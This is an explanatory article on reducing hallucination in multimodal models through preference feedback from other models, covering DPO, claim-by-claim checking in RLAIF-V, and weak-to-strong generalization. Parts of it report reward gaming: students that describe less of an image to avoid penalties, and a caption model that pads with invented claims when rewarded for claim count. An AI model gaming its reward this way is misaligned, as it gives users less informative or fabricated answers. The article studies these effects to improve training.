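# Feedback from smaller or peer models for aligning large multimodal models

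## What does it mean to train a multimodal model on another model's feedback?

A multimodal model is a language model that takes images, and sometimes video, as well as text, and answers in text. People use such models to describe photographs, read documents and answer questions about charts. Their best-known fault is hallucination, a statement in an answer that the image does not support. One remedy is to train on feedback from a second model, which compares several answers to the same question about an image and marks the better ones. Further training then makes the first model more likely to give answers like the better ones. The model being trained is the student. The labeler is the model whose judgments decide which training answers count as better, and a judge is any model that scores or compares answers, for whatever purpose. The obvious choice of labeler is a model more capable than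 the student. The harder cases are a labeler of about the same ability, a weaker one, or the student itself.

### From image to text

Most multimodal models have three parts. A vision encoder turns the image into a list of numerical vectors, roughly one for each small patch. A connector converts those vectors into the form a language model uses for tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The language model then processes the converted vectors together with the prompt and writes the answer token by token.

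LLaVA, an open model from 2023 on which much of the feedback research builds, is one of the simplest examples of this design. In the notation of *Visual Instruction Tuning* (2023), CLIP, a pretrained vision encoder, converts an image $X_v$ into features $Z_v = g(X_v)$. A single trainable matrix $W$ maps these to $H_v = W \cdot Z_v$, vectors of the same length as the word vectors of Vicuna, the language model. Vicuna then processes them as extra tokens in the text.

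Newer models keep this design but use larger components. The *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025), from Alibaba's Qwen team, describes the connector as a small two-layer network that merges each two-by-two block of image features into one visual token. The language models range from 2 billion to 235 billion parameters. The vision encoder has about 400 million (300 million in the two smallest models), so it accounts for less than 0.2% of the parameters in the largest model. The successor, Qwen3.5, learned from mixed text, images and video from the start, but *Ovis-Embedding* (2026) describes it as still using a vision encoder to feed visual tokens to the language model.

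### Why the answer departs from the image

*Aligning Large Multimodal Models with Factually Augmented RLHF* (Sun, Shen and colleagues, 2023) gives an example of the problem. A photograph shows a motorcycle parked at the side of a road with nobody on it. When asked the gender of the person riding it, LLaVA answered that the rider is a woman, and a version with extra fine-tuning on human-annotated data answered that the rider is a man.

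*Aligning Modalities in Vision Large Language Models via Preference Fine-tuning* (Zhou, Cui and colleagues, 2024) points out that a multimodal model can hallucinate even when its language model is factual and its visual features are good, because the two learn separately and the joint training that connects them is imperfect. In the paper's example, a model is given a picture of a knife and a plate with some noise added. Asked to continue a sentence that has just mentioned the knife, it rates "fork" as more likely than "plate", presumably because knives and forks often appear together in training data. *ReactBench* (2026) sorts the causes proposed in earlier research into four levels: skewed or noisy training data, a large language model that overpowers a weaker encoder, the training objective of predicting the next token, and attention to the image that fades as an answer grows longer.

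Sun and colleagues add a cause that bears directly on feedback, the example answers a model is trained to imitate. LLaVA learned to converse from about 150,000 dialogues that a text-only version of GPT-4 wrote from captions and object positions, without access to the images, and some of those dialogues describe things the images do not show. Even accurate answers can do harm, because their writer does not know which details the student model's encoder picks up. A student that imitates them learns to guess at details it cannot make out.

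*When Prompts Override Vision* (Khayatan, Parekh and colleagues, 2026) tests how much of a multimodal model's error comes from perception and how much from language. For a photograph of a baseball game with no baseball cap in it, the test asks whether the image contains a baseball bat (present), a statue (absent and unrelated) and a baseball cap (absent but plausible), and then asks what logo appears on the batter's cap. Qwen2-VL-7B, a 7-billion-parameter model, answered 92.5% of the first kind of question correctly, 97.9% of the second and 86.8% of the third, but it rejected the false assumption in the fourth only 59.3% of the time. LLaVA-1.5-7B already did poorly on the third kind, with 54.6% correct. So for everyday objects in ordinary photographs, these models mostly have the visual information but fail to use it, which is encouraging for training methods that change which answers a model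 favors. The test does not cover small print, crowded scenes or fine detail, where perception may well be the limit.

Larger models still have this problem. Across the 11 models in *VTK-Bench* (2026), errors caused by misleading text supplied with the image fall substantially with scale, but errors caused by the model's own linguistic expectations remain the main failure. The benchmark has only 300 samples, so this finding is tentative.

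### Preference pairs, reward models and DPO

Ordinary fine-tuning trains a model to imitate good answers. Sun and colleagues tried to reduce hallucination this way, using an automatic scorer to discard 30%, 50% or 70% of LLaVA's training data before fine-tuning again. Scores on hallucination tests hardly changed. They suggest one reason is that the model never received a negative signal about its own mistakes.

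A preference pair consists of two answers to the same image and prompt, with one marked as better. For a photo of a motorcycle, "no one is riding it" might be preferred to "the rider is a woman". There are two common ways to learn from such pairs. The older one first trains a reward model, which gives any answer $y$ to an input $x$ a numerical score $r(x, y)$. This training uses the Bradley–Terry model, in which a labeler prefers $y_w$ to $y_l$ with probability $\sigma(r(x, y_w) - r(x, y_l))$, where $\sigma(z) = 1/(1 + e^{-z})$ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Reinforcement learning then trains the student to produce answers with high scores, with a penalty for moving too far from the model it started as.

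Direct preference optimization (DPO) dispenses with the separate reward model. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, start from the fact that the penalized reinforcement learning problem has a known best solution, in which the trained model's probability for an answer is its original probability multiplied by $\exp(r(x, y)/\beta)$ and a normalizing factor. Turned around, this gives the reward in terms of the two probabilities:

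$$r(x, y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

The awkward term $Z(x)$ depends only on the input, so it cancels when one subtracts the reward of one answer from that of another. What remains is a loss that one can compute from the student alone. It is easiest to read with a shorthand, $h(y)$, for how far training has moved the log-probability of an answer:

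$$h(y) = \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$$

The loss is then

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}} \, \log \sigma \left[ \beta \left( h(y_w) - h(y_l) \right) \right]$$

Here $x$ is the image and prompt, $y_w$ is the preferred answer, $y_l$ is the rejected one, and $\mathcal{D}$ is the set of preference pairs over which $\mathbb{E}$ averages. The student, with its current parameters $\theta$, writes the answer $y$ with probability $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$, and the reference model writes it with probability $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$. The reference model is normally a frozen copy of the student from before this training. The constant $\beta$ sets how close the student should stay to the reference model.

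Each training step pushes the probability of the preferred answer up and that of the rejected one down, most strongly on pairs that the student currently ranks the wrong way round. At the start the student and its reference are identical, so both logarithms are zero and the loss on every pair is $\log 2$, about 0.69. Suppose $\beta = 0.1$, and training doubles the probability of the preferred answer and halves that of the rejected one. The bracket then equals $0.1 \times \log 4 \approx 0.14$, and the loss falls to about 0.63. The loss depends only on the gap between the two answers, so it can fall even while the preferred answer becomes less likely.

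The formula also has no term for whether either answer is true. If the labeler marks the hallucinated answer as better, the same procedure makes that hallucination more likely. The quality of the feedback depends entirely on the choice of pairs and their labels.

### How researchers count hallucinations

A few tests recur throughout this literature. CHAIR compares the objects named in a free-form image description with a list of the objects in the image. It measures the share of named objects that are absent and the share of descriptions that name at least one absent object. Object HalBench applies the same idea to detailed descriptions, measuring the share of responses that contain any hallucinated object (the response-level rate) and the share of mentioned objects that are hallucinated (the mention-level rate). POPE consists of yes-or-no questions about whether a named object is in the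 image. AMBER is broader, with more than 15,000 samples. The part most relevant here also consists of short factual questions, scored by accuracy and F1, which combines precision and recall.

Sun and colleagues introduced MMHal-Bench, a set of 96 open-ended questions chosen because an early LLaVA model hallucinated on them. GPT-4 grades each answer from 0 to 6 by comparing it with a human-written answer and a list of the image's contents. MHumanEval combines these 96 questions with 50 prompts from Object HalBench, and people judge whether each of the 146 answers contains a hallucination.

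### From human labels to model labels

The first labels came from people. Gunjal, Yin and Bas (2024), in *Detecting and Preventing Hallucinations in Large Vision Language Models*, had ten annotators mark the accurate and inaccurate parts of 16,000 image descriptions by InstructBLIP, an early multimodal model. They trained a reward model on these marks and used it for best-of-N selection, sampling N answers and returning the one the reward model scored highest. With 64 samples, the hallucination rate fell by 55%. Sun and colleagues collected 10,000 comparisons from crowdworkers for about $3,000, telling them to favor the answer with fewer hallucinations and to consider helpfulness only after that. They used the comparisons to train LLaVA-RLHF, which they believe is the first multimodal model trained by reinforcement learning from human feedback.

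Within months, Li, Xie and colleagues (2023) were using a model instead of crowdworkers to judge answers, in *Silkie*. They gathered about 80,000 instructions and had four models from a pool of 12 answer each one. GPT-4V, OpenAI's proprietary multimodal model, then rated every answer for helpfulness, faithfulness to the image and ethical considerations. They ranked the four answers by average rating and dropped ties, which left up to six preference pairs per instruction. They then trained Qwen-VL-Chat, an open 7-billion-parameter model, on these pairs with DPO to produce Silkie.

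*VLFeedback* (Li, Xie and colleagues, 2024) enlarged the dataset to 82,400 instructions and 399,400 pairs, at about 0.4 cents per instruction. Silkie's score on MMHal-Bench rose modestly, from 2.89 to 3.02, and its perception score on MME, a general test of multimodal ability, rose from 1,439 to 1,540. The labels seem about as good as human ones for overall quality. The 2023 version reported 83.1% agreement between GPT-4V and human annotators on 100 comparisons. The later check, on 200 comparisons, found 76% agreement, but it is more informative because it also measured how often people agreed with one another, which was also 76%. Some of the disagreements arose because GPT-4V misjudged what was in the picture.

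A control experiment in *VLFeedback* helps to show that the student learns more from the ratings than it would from just being trained to prefer GPT-4V's answers. When the preferred answer was always the one GPT-4V had written, whatever its rating, the student's MME perception score dropped to 1,210, well below the untrained model's. The student had picked up GPT-4V's habit of giving detailed answers and stopped following the required output format.

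Zhou and colleagues instead had GPT-4V insert plausible errors into 17,000 existing reference answers, then used the originals as the preferred answers and the altered versions as the rejected ones. Inserting mistakes is presumably easier for GPT-4V than finding them, but the method requires trustworthy reference answers.

All of this is a form of distillation, in which a better model passes some of its ability to a worse one. *RLAIF-V* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), which turned to open models as labelers, calls it "a temporary solution". Feedback from GPT-4V can bring an open model closer to GPT-4V, but it offers no guidance to a developer training the best model, who has no better model to use as a labeler. When the labeler is stronger, it is also unclear whether a gain comes from the labeler's better perception or from the comparison procedure itself. Only experiments without a stronger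 labeler can distinguish the two.

### Stronger and weaker labelers

A labeler can be stronger than its student, as GPT-4V was for Qwen-VL-Chat. It can also be a peer with about the same capability, a weaker model, or, in self-feedback, the student itself or an earlier copy of it. Published descriptions do not always match these categories. Yu and colleagues present their method as learning from peers, but their 7-billion-parameter student learned from LLaVA-NeXT, a clearly stronger 34-billion-parameter model that hallucinated in 12.6% of its answers on Object HalBench, compared with the student's 54.5%. Their other experiment used no stronger model, because a 12-billion-parameter model labeled its own answers.

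Parameter count can be a misleading measure of a model's strength. Newer models often beat older and larger ones. For example, the 32-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL outscores the previous generation's 72-billion-parameter model on reasoning tasks. A larger model may also have little or no extra capacity for vision. Within the Qwen3-VL family, the 8-billion and 235-billion models start from the same 400-million-parameter vision encoder, so almost all of the difference in size is in the language model. And in *VLFeedback*, GPT-4V rated the 13-billion-parameter version of InstructBLIP slightly lower than the 7-billion one.

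Judging is also a different task from answering, and the information a judge is given can matter more than its general ability. The version of GPT-4 that grades MMHal-Bench can't take images, but given a human-written answer and a list of the image's contents, it agreed with people in 94% of cases on whether an answer contained a hallucination. Similarly, when the Qwen team trained Qwen3-VL, one of the judges was the team's older 72-billion-parameter model, which scored answers against a correct reference. A weak judge that has the correct answer is in a much better position than one that has only the image, so claims about weak labelers should be read with that difference in mind.

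The hope that a weaker labeler might suffice has a name, weak-to-strong generalization: a stronger student performing better than the weaker supervisor whose labels trained it. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, studied it with language models of the GPT-4 family. They trained a small model on correct labels, had it label new examples, and fine-tuned a large model on those imperfect labels. The large model could simply have copied the small one's errors. Their reason for expecting better is that a strong pretrained model already has most of the relevant knowledge, so that the labels need only bring it out. To measure success they also trained the large model on correct labels, as a ceiling, and computed the performance gap recovered:

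$$\text{PGR} = \frac{\text{student trained on weak labels} - \text{weak supervisor}}{\text{student trained on correct labels} - \text{weak supervisor}}$$

A value of 0 means that the student did no better than its supervisor, and 1 means that training on weak labels did not reduce its performance. When a GPT-2-level model supervised GPT-4 on language tasks, the value was typically about 0.5, and nearly 0.8 with an added loss term that encouraged confident predictions. It was much lower for predicting which of two chatbot answers people prefer, which is the task closest to a labeler's work. The argument applies to images only if the student can already pick up the relevant detail from the picture, because labels that only draw out existing knowledge are unlikely to supply that ability.

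## How can checking one claim at a time make a modest model a useful labeler?

A detailed description of a photograph can contain a dozen separate statements, most of them correct. To grade it as a whole, a judge has to find the wrong statements, decide how much each one matters and disregard the writing style, in a single response. Open multimodal models do this poorly. Claim-level checking makes the task easier. A language model first splits the answer into atomic claims, single factual statements such as "the clock reads around 11:20", and the judge then checks each one separately against the image. RLAIF-V, which Yu and colleagues developed to replace GPT-4V with open models, builds all its preference pairs this way.

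### From sampled answers to preference pairs

The procedure starts with an image and a prompt from one of seven existing datasets, which cover everyday photographs, film stills, landmarks and pictures containing text. The student answers the same prompt several times with the same decoding settings but a different random seed, so the answers differ only by chance.

Yu and colleagues call this a deconfounded strategy because it removes differences unrelated to accuracy. If the two answers in a pair came from different models, they would also differ in length, wording and layout, and DPO would reinforce those differences too. A student can easily pick up the writer's habits instead of its accuracy, as Li and colleagues found when they always preferred answers written by GPT-4V. Two samples from one student share its style, so they differ mostly in content. They are also on-policy, meaning that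 they come from the current student, so they contain the mistakes it actually makes.

Next, a language model splits each answer into claims. It is instructed to extract the facts from the question and answer, rewrite them as self-contained sentences and leave out opinions. It then turns each claim into a yes-or-no question, such as "Does the clock read around 11:20?", and keeps any negation, because dropping a "not" would invert the verdict. Neither step requires the image, so a small text model can handle both. Yu and colleagues collected 2,000 examples from the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3, an open language model, and fine-tuned the 8-billion-parameter version on them.

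The labeler receives the image and one question at a time. Yu and colleagues do not have it write out a verdict. They compare the probability it assigns to the answer "yes", $p_{\text{yes}}$, with the probability it assigns to "no", $p_{\text{no}}$, and reject the claim if "no" is more likely. The score of an answer $y$ with claims $c_1, \ldots, c_m$ is minus the number of rejected claims:

$$S(y) = -n_{\text{rej}}(y) = -\sum_{i=1}^{m} \mathbb{1}\left[p_{\text{no}}(c_i) > p_{\text{yes}}(c_i)\right]$$

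The symbol $\mathbb{1}[\cdot]$ equals 1 when the condition in the brackets holds and 0 otherwise. Any two answers to the same prompt can form a preference pair if their scores differ, with the higher-scoring one as the preferred answer. To save computing time, the method keeps at most two randomly chosen pairs per prompt, which reduces performance only slightly.

The score tends to favor short answers, because an answer that makes fewer statements gives the labeler fewer chances to reject one. Yu and colleagues therefore drop pairs in which the preferred answer is too short, until the average lengths of preferred and rejected answers differ by less than one word. The two answers in an individual pair can still differ in length.

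Finally, DPO trains the student on these pairs, and the cycle repeats. A fixed dataset becomes less useful during training, because the student learns little from examples of mistakes it no longer makes. RLAIF-V runs for four rounds, and in each one the latest version of the student writes new answers to 4,000 prompts. For a 7-billion-parameter student, collecting the feedback took 48 hours on a machine with eight A100 processors, while training took 6. Later work has tried to make feedback collection more efficient. The claim-checking baseline in *A Glance Is All You Need* (2026) submits the claims from all candidate captions of an image in a single call and gets back a list of true-or-false verdicts. This takes less computation, but it again gives the judge a long and mixed task, which claim-level checking was meant to avoid.

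### An example with two answers

Suppose that two descriptions of the same photograph contain six claims each. Answer A has one false claim and answer B has three. The labeler rejects 80% of false claims, but it also wrongly rejects 10% of true ones. The expected numbers of rejections are:

- Answer A: $1 \times 0.8 + 5 \times 0.1 = 1.3$
- Answer B: $3 \times 0.8 + 3 \times 0.1 = 2.7$

On average, then, the better answer wins comfortably. More generally, let $d$ be the share of false claims that the labeler rejects and $e$ the share of true claims that it rejects. An answer with $m$ claims, $f$ of them false, can expect

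$$\mathbb{E}[n_{\text{rej}}] = d f + e(m - f) = e m + (d - e) f$$

rejections. For answers with equal numbers of claims, only the second term matters. Each additional false claim costs $d - e$ points, or 0.7 here. So the labeler can be wrong quite often and still rank answers correctly on average, provided that it rejects false claims more often than true ones. The first term is the length bias. With this labeler, ten additional true claims would add one expected rejection, more than an answer loses by having one of its claims false instead of true.

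The labeler can still rank a single pair incorrectly. It might reject the false claim in A along with one of A's true claims, for a count of 2. It might reject only one of the three false claims in B and accept the rest, for a count of 1. B would then be preferred because its count is lower.

If the labeler's errors are independent of one another, A gets fewer rejections than B about 79% of the time, the two tie about 15% of the time, and B gets fewer about 5% of the time. Ties produce no pair, so about 94% of the pairs are correct. The labeler's accuracy on individual claims is lower, at 85% on an even mix of true and false ones. Pairs are less reliable when A and B are closer in quality. If B had only two false claims, the order would be right 59% of the time and reversed 14% of the time, so about 81% of the pairs would be correct.

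Real errors are unlikely to be independent. A labeler that mistakes a statue for a person may accept every claim about what that person is wearing, holding and doing. Counting more claims averages out random slips but does not correct a systematic misreading of the image.

### How much the decomposition contributes

To test the procedure, Yu and colleagues trained LLaVA-1.5-7B on pairs from different sources. People also checked a sample of the pairs. The last row shows the same model without this training. Lower is better for the two Object HalBench columns.

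| Source of the labels | Human agreement with the pairs | Object HalBench, responses | Object HalBench, mentions | AMBER accuracy | AMBER F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-NeXT 34B, claim by claim | 96.7% | 20.6% | 10.4% | 80.5 | 86.0 |
| LLaVA-NeXT 34B, whole answers | 66.7% | 53.1% | 26.2% | 73.5 | 77.7 |
| OmniLMM 12B, claim by claim | 90.0% | 33.0% | 17.5% | 75.2 | 78.2 |
| GPT-4V (VLFeedback) | 92.3% | 37.9% | 21.0% | 72.8 | 82.6 |
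| No feedback | – | 54.5% | 27.8% | 73.5 | 77.7 |

When LLaVA-NeXT graded whole answers, training on its preferences reduced the share of responses with a hallucinated object by only slightly more than one percentage point and left the AMBER scores unchanged. When the same model checked one claim at a time, training on its feedback cut that share by more than half.

The agreement figures are weaker evidence than the hallucination rates. A pair counts as correct if people consider the labeler's preferred answer at least as good as the other one, so ties count in the labeler's favor and random labels would score above 50%. That makes 66.7% look rather poor. The sample may also have been small. The figures for the three open-model rows all correspond to whole numbers of pairs out of 30 (29, 20 and 27), and if there were only 30 pairs, the gap between the two claim-level labelers would be two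 pairs.

The two versions also differ in more than the size of the unit being judged. In the whole-answer version, the labeler followed a long prompt and gave one score for both helpfulness and trustworthiness, whereas in the claim-level version it judged only whether a statement was true. Some of the improvement may come from this narrower question. Having the labeler score whole answers on accuracy alone would help separate the two effects.

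The OmniLMM row is the most relevant to modest labelers. This open 12-billion-parameter model checked one claim at a time and produced much better training data than a model nearly three times its size that graded whole answers. LLaVA-NeXT did even better with the same procedure, so the quality of the labeler still matters. OmniLMM is smaller than LLaVA-NeXT, but it is larger than the student and hallucinates far less (in 19.4% of its responses on Object HalBench), so this experiment does not show what happens when the labeler is weaker than the student.

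This comparison does not show that OmniLMM is a better judge than GPT-4V. The GPT-4V pairs come from VLFeedback, which drew its answers from a pool of 12 models, including GPT-4V, and also rated those answers for helpfulness and ethics. The GPT-4V row therefore mixes the effect of the labeler with the effects of off-policy answers and broader criteria. People agreed with GPT-4V's pairs slightly more often than with OmniLMM's, and the student trained on GPT-4V's pairs had a higher AMBER F1.

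In a separate experiment, Yu and colleagues scored answers by the percentage of claims rejected instead of the number. Human agreement fell from 96.7% to 83.3%, and the student hallucinated in 27.1% of Object HalBench responses instead of 13.3%. (These rates are not comparable with those in the table, which come from different training runs.) A likely reason for the worse results is that a percentage rewards padding. An answer with two false claims out of 12 has a lower error rate than one with a single false claim out of five, despite having twice as many errors.

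### Other ways to check answers piece by piece

Before RLAIF-V, *FaithScore* (Jing, Li and colleagues, 2023) proposed checking image descriptions claim by claim as a way to evaluate models. ChatGPT separates descriptive phrases ("a white bird") from interpretation ("which is likely a swan"), because only the descriptive phrases can be checked against the picture. It then splits those phrases into facts about objects, relations, colors, counts and other attributes, and an open model verifies each fact. The score is the share of facts that the image supports. Its correlation with human ratings of faithfulness was 0.48, compared with 0.17 for CHAIR. CHAIR found only 2.4 objects per answer on average, while human annotators found 11.3 facts.

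Jing and colleagues also measured how accurately different open models verify single facts. LLaVA-1.5 did best, at 85.1%, and the original LLaVA did worst, at 67.2%. These figures somewhat overstate the models' ability. Human annotators gave the answers in this dataset average faithfulness scores of 0.77 and 0.78, and if about that share of the facts was true, a verifier that always answered yes would have been right nearly 80% of the time. Jing and colleagues argue that a hallucination-prone model can still be a useful verifier because giving a short yes-or-no answer leaves it less opportunity to make things up.

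Jing and Du (2024), in *FGAIF*, turned this evaluation method into training feedback for LLaVA-7B. ChatGPT extracts facts about the existence of objects, their attributes and their relations, and LLaVA-1.5 checks them. A phrase counts as hallucinated if it contains at least one false fact of the relevant kind. Three reward models, one for each kind of error, learn to predict these labels, and reinforcement learning then gives the student a reward at the end of each phrase instead of one for the whole answer. The student scored 3.09 on MMHal-Bench, up from 1.76 without reinforcement learning. A version with a single reward model for whole answers reached 2.41. That version also learned from AI labels, so the comparison is better evidence for the value of showing the student where its errors are than for the accuracy of the labels. Removing the reward for object existence hurt performance more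 than removing either of the others.

Some schemes work with whole sentences. In *Detecting and Mitigating Hallucination in Large Vision Language Models*, Xiao, Huang and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4 and GPT-4V mark the hallucinated sentences in a set of answers and record each error's type, reason and severity. They used these annotations to train an open model to detect errors in new answers. LLaVA-1.5-13B then rewrites those answers to remove the errors, and each rewritten answer forms a preference pair with its original. The complete method, which includes a weighting for severity, is called HSA-DPO.

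Their ablations support the same conclusion as Yu and colleagues' experiments. LLaVA-1.5 hallucinated in 46.3% of its Object HalBench responses before training and 5.3% afterward. When the rewriter tried to improve answers without knowing which sentences were wrong, the rate fell only to 42.1%. With GPT-4V's coarser feedback on whole answers, it fell to 17.0%. So an ordinary open model can repair an answer once it has a list of the errors, and finding the errors is the difficult part.

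The detector also did better than GPT-4V, one of the models that supplied its labels. On MHaluBench, a hallucination detection benchmark, its F1 score for individual claims was 85.5, compared with 79.1 for GPT-4V without additional tools. This is less surprising given that the labels for image descriptions came from GPT-4, which worked from existing annotations of the objects and their positions and did not have to rely on its own reading of the image. By the authors' estimate, 16,000 preference pairs cost $600 with this pipeline, $1,600 with GPT-4V and $4,800 with human annotators.

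*Painting with Words* (Ye, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) introduced FeedQuill, which is closer to RLAIF-V. To reduce the influence of any one model's errors, FeedQuill combines several open models' yes-or-no verdicts on each claim. It then trains reward models on the resulting preferences.

| Scheme | What extracts or locates the statements | What checks them against the image | Purpose | Role of proprietary models |
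|---|---|---|---|---|
| FaithScore, Jing and colleagues | ChatGPT | LLaVA-1.5 | Evaluation | Splitting |
| FGAIF, Jing and Du | ChatGPT | LLaVA-1.5 | Reward models and reinforcement learning | Splitting |
| HSA-DPO, Xiao and colleagues | Open detector, by sentence | The same detector | DPO | Labels for training the detector |
| FeedQuill, Ye, Zeng and colleagues | A language model | Several open models | Reward models and reinforcement learning | GPT-4o writes the caption prompts |
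| RLAIF-V, Yu and colleagues | Llama 3 8B | LLaVA-NeXT or OmniLMM | DPO | None |

In FaithScore and FGAIF, the proprietary model processes only text, and Yu and colleagues' fine-tuned Llama suggests that an open model can do this instead. HSA-DPO depends more on proprietary models because it uses GPT-4 and GPT-4V to judge what is false.

### What a count of rejected claims leaves out

The most serious gap in checking claims one at a time is that it misses omissions. An answer that describes a crowded market as "a street with some people" contains no false claims and gets a perfect score. The length filter in RLAIF-V discourages this only indirectly, since a vague description can be as long as an informative one. Jing and colleagues acknowledge the same weakness in FaithScore and suggest reporting average answer length alongside it. Jing and Du suspect that InstructBLIP beat their own model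 on FaithScore and CHAIR because it tends to give short answers.

Student models do seem to respond to this incentive. AMBER also includes a free-form description task that measures coverage, the share of an image's annotated objects that a description mentions. After HSA-DPO, LLaVA-1.5's coverage fell from 51.0% to 47.3%. Alqahtani, Alharthi and Behzad (2026), in *Beyond Seeing*, trained a 7-billion-parameter LLaVA-1.5 on the pairs that Xiao and colleagues released, and coverage fell in all four of their versions, from 51.7% to between 49.6% and 50.4%. These losses are small compared with the drop in hallucinations, but they suggest that part of the improvement comes from describing less of the image.

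One remedy is to reward quantity as well as accuracy. Ye, Zeng and colleagues tested both rewards on LLaVA-1.5-7B with DeCapBench, their own benchmark for the accuracy and completeness of detailed captions. The model scored 24.5 before this training. Rewarding only the share of correct claims raised the score to 25.2, while rewarding only the number of claims lowered it to 10.0, presumably because the student learned to pad its captions with made-up claims. Using both rewards raised it to 34.5. Neither reward requires a reference caption, so a modest labeler can supply both.

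A caption can make many correct claims and still be a poor description. *BalCapRL* (Ye, Saveris and colleagues, 2026) therefore counts a claim as correct only if it is true and refers to something a person could point to in the image, which excludes empty commentary. It also rewards fluency, unless the caption is much shorter or longer than a reference caption. To measure completeness, it checks how many of the reference's claims also appear in the student's caption. With LLaVA-1.5-7B, this gave slightly better results than FeedQuill on FeedQuill's own metric (36.6 against 34.5). A modest model can check the claims in an answer, but judging what the answer left out requires knowing everything important in the image. In *BalCapRL*, that knowledge came from a stronger model, GPT-5-mini, which wrote the reference captions.

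Splitting an answer into claims can also remove context that a claim needs. If only one of two men in a photograph wears a hat and the answer puts it on the wrong man, the claim "the man is wearing a hat" may still pass. RLAIF-V's instruction to write self-contained sentences helps if the splitter keeps enough detail to show which man is meant. Claims that assume something false cause a related problem. "The woman's umbrella is red" becomes a question about color even if the picture shows no woman, and Khayatan and colleagues' baseball-cap questions showed that models often accept such assumptions. A good splitter would list the woman's existence as a separate claim, giving the labeler a chance to catch the error.

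A labeler may also be biased toward answering yes or no. In Jing and Du's results on POPE, the original LLaVA-7B answered yes 99.2% of the time and was right about half the time, no better than guessing. The 13-billion-parameter version answered yes 73.7% of the time. A labeler that always answered yes would reject no claims, so every pair of answers would tie and there would be no training data. Always answering no would do more harm, because the labeler would reject every claim and the answer with fewer claims would always win.

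A model can also flag too much. Xiao and colleagues asked LLaVA-1.6-34B to identify hallucinated passages, with two examples in the prompt. It flagged every passage that contained a hallucination, but only 55.5% of the passages it flagged contained one, and its overall accuracy was 56.7%. The same model, under the name LLaVA-NeXT 34B, was the labeler for the best row in Yu and colleagues' table. The two tests use different data, so they are not strictly comparable, but the form of the question seems to matter a great deal. In principle, developers could correct a consistent bias by requiring $p_{\text{no}}$ to exceed $p_{\text{yes}}$ by some margin, positive or negative, but they would need a set of claims with known answers to choose that margin.

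A simple count also treats every false claim alike. A wrong shade of blue costs as much as an invented child in the road. In practice the weights are somewhat arbitrary, because an invented person whom the answer goes on to describe can produce several false claims, while one mentioned in passing produces only one. HSA-DPO tries to take importance into account. Each hallucinated sentence gets a severity from 1 (a minor detail) to 3 (a major error that changes the viewer's understanding of the scene), other sentences get 0, and the average $\bar{s}$ over the rejected answer enters the DPO loss. With $h(y)$ again standing for how far training has moved the log-probability of an answer, the loss is

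$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{HSA}} = -\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}} \, \log \sigma \left[ \beta \left( h(y_w) - \bar{s} \, h(y_l) \right) \right]$$

Plain DPO corresponds to $\bar{s} = 1$. HSA-DPO averages over sentences, so an answer with one major error in six sentences has a weight of only 0.5. At the start of training, HSA-DPO therefore penalizes that answer less strongly than plain DPO does.

The evidence that severity weights help is weak. Xiao and colleagues report hallucination rates on Object HalBench of 5.3% with the weights and 6.7% without them. Alqahtani and colleagues found rates of 38.0% with the weights and 37.7% without them. They trained for a single pass through the data and did not repeat their runs, so a small benefit is still possible, but most of the improvement clearly comes from the pairs themselves.

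Finally, the splitter can make mistakes before the labeler checks anything. When Jing and colleagues checked 100 samples, they found that ChatGPT had invented only 2% of the facts it extracted. It also listed some facts twice, such as "There are two suitcases", which would double the penalty for a single error under RLAIF-V's rule. Together, these mistakes have a larger effect than one would expect from the 2% figure. When the annotators' corrected lists of facts replaced ChatGPT's and the same model verified them, the correlation between FaithScore and human ratings rose from 0.48 to 0.58.

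A splitter that rewrites sentences may also correct their errors, so that the labeler approves a claim that wasn't in the student's output. *Decomposed Entailment for Factuality Checking and Hallucination Detection* (2026), which deals with text only, avoids this by instructing small local models to copy claims word for word. In image descriptions, however, a copied claim can lack the context needed to check it. A labeler that receives only the image and the sentence "He is holding it in his left hand" can't determine who "he" is or what "it" refers to.

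## Can a weaker model's feedback improve a stronger one?

Claim-level checking let OmniLMM, an open 12-billion-parameter model, produce useful training labels, but its student was smaller and more prone to hallucination than OmniLMM. In many results that researchers describe as learning from peers or small judges, either the labeler was stronger than the student, or it was small but had learned to judge from a much better source.

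### A 7B student and its 34B labeler

Yu and colleagues report that their 7-billion-parameter student hallucinated less than LLaVA-NeXT 34B, the model that labeled its training answers, though this holds on about half of their measures. Their measures include MMStar, a 1,500-question test of general ability, and RefoMB, their own benchmark, which compares each answer with GPT-4V's.

| Measure | Student before | Student after | Labeler |
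|---|---|---|---|
| Object HalBench, responses (lower is better) | 54.5 | 10.5 | 12.6 |
| Object HalBench, mentions (lower is better) | 27.8 | 5.2 | 6.4 |
| MHumanEval, hallucinated answers (lower is better) | 67.1 | 44.5 | 53.4 |
| MMHal-Bench, hallucinated answers (lower is better) | 63.5 | 32.3 | 34.4 |
| RefoMB, wins on trustworthiness | 36.9 | 47.2 | 44.4 |
| RefoMB, wins overall | 16.2 | 22.5 | 35.4 |
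| MMHal-Bench, score out of 6 | 1.86 | 2.95 | 3.31 |
| AMBER, accuracy | 73.5 | 76.8 | 81.4 |
| AMBER, F1 | 77.7 | 84.5 | 85.4 |
| MMStar | 33.3 | 35.4 | 51.6 |

The student leads the labeler on measures of how often free-form answers are untrustworthy, but it trails on every test that rewards informative answers, correct yes-or-no answers or general ability. Some of the student's leads are small. The MMHal-Bench rates correspond to 31 hallucinated answers out of 96 for the student and 33 for the labeler, and the MHumanEval rates to 65 and 78 out of 146. The labeler's lead in AMBER accuracy is based on thousands of questions.

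A student can overtake its labeler on one ability because the student writes the responses it learns from, while the labeler, LLaVA-NeXT, only answers yes-or-no questions about single claims. The student never imitates LLaVA-NeXT's answers, so it does not directly pick up LLaVA-NeXT's tendency to invent objects in long descriptions. Before training, 45.5% of the student's Object HalBench responses contained no hallucinated object. If every response were an independent draw, ten attempts at the same prompt would include at least one clean response 99.8% of the time, but real attempts vary less because some pictures mislead a model every time. The labeler only has to recognize the cleaner responses, and DPO then makes responses like them more common.

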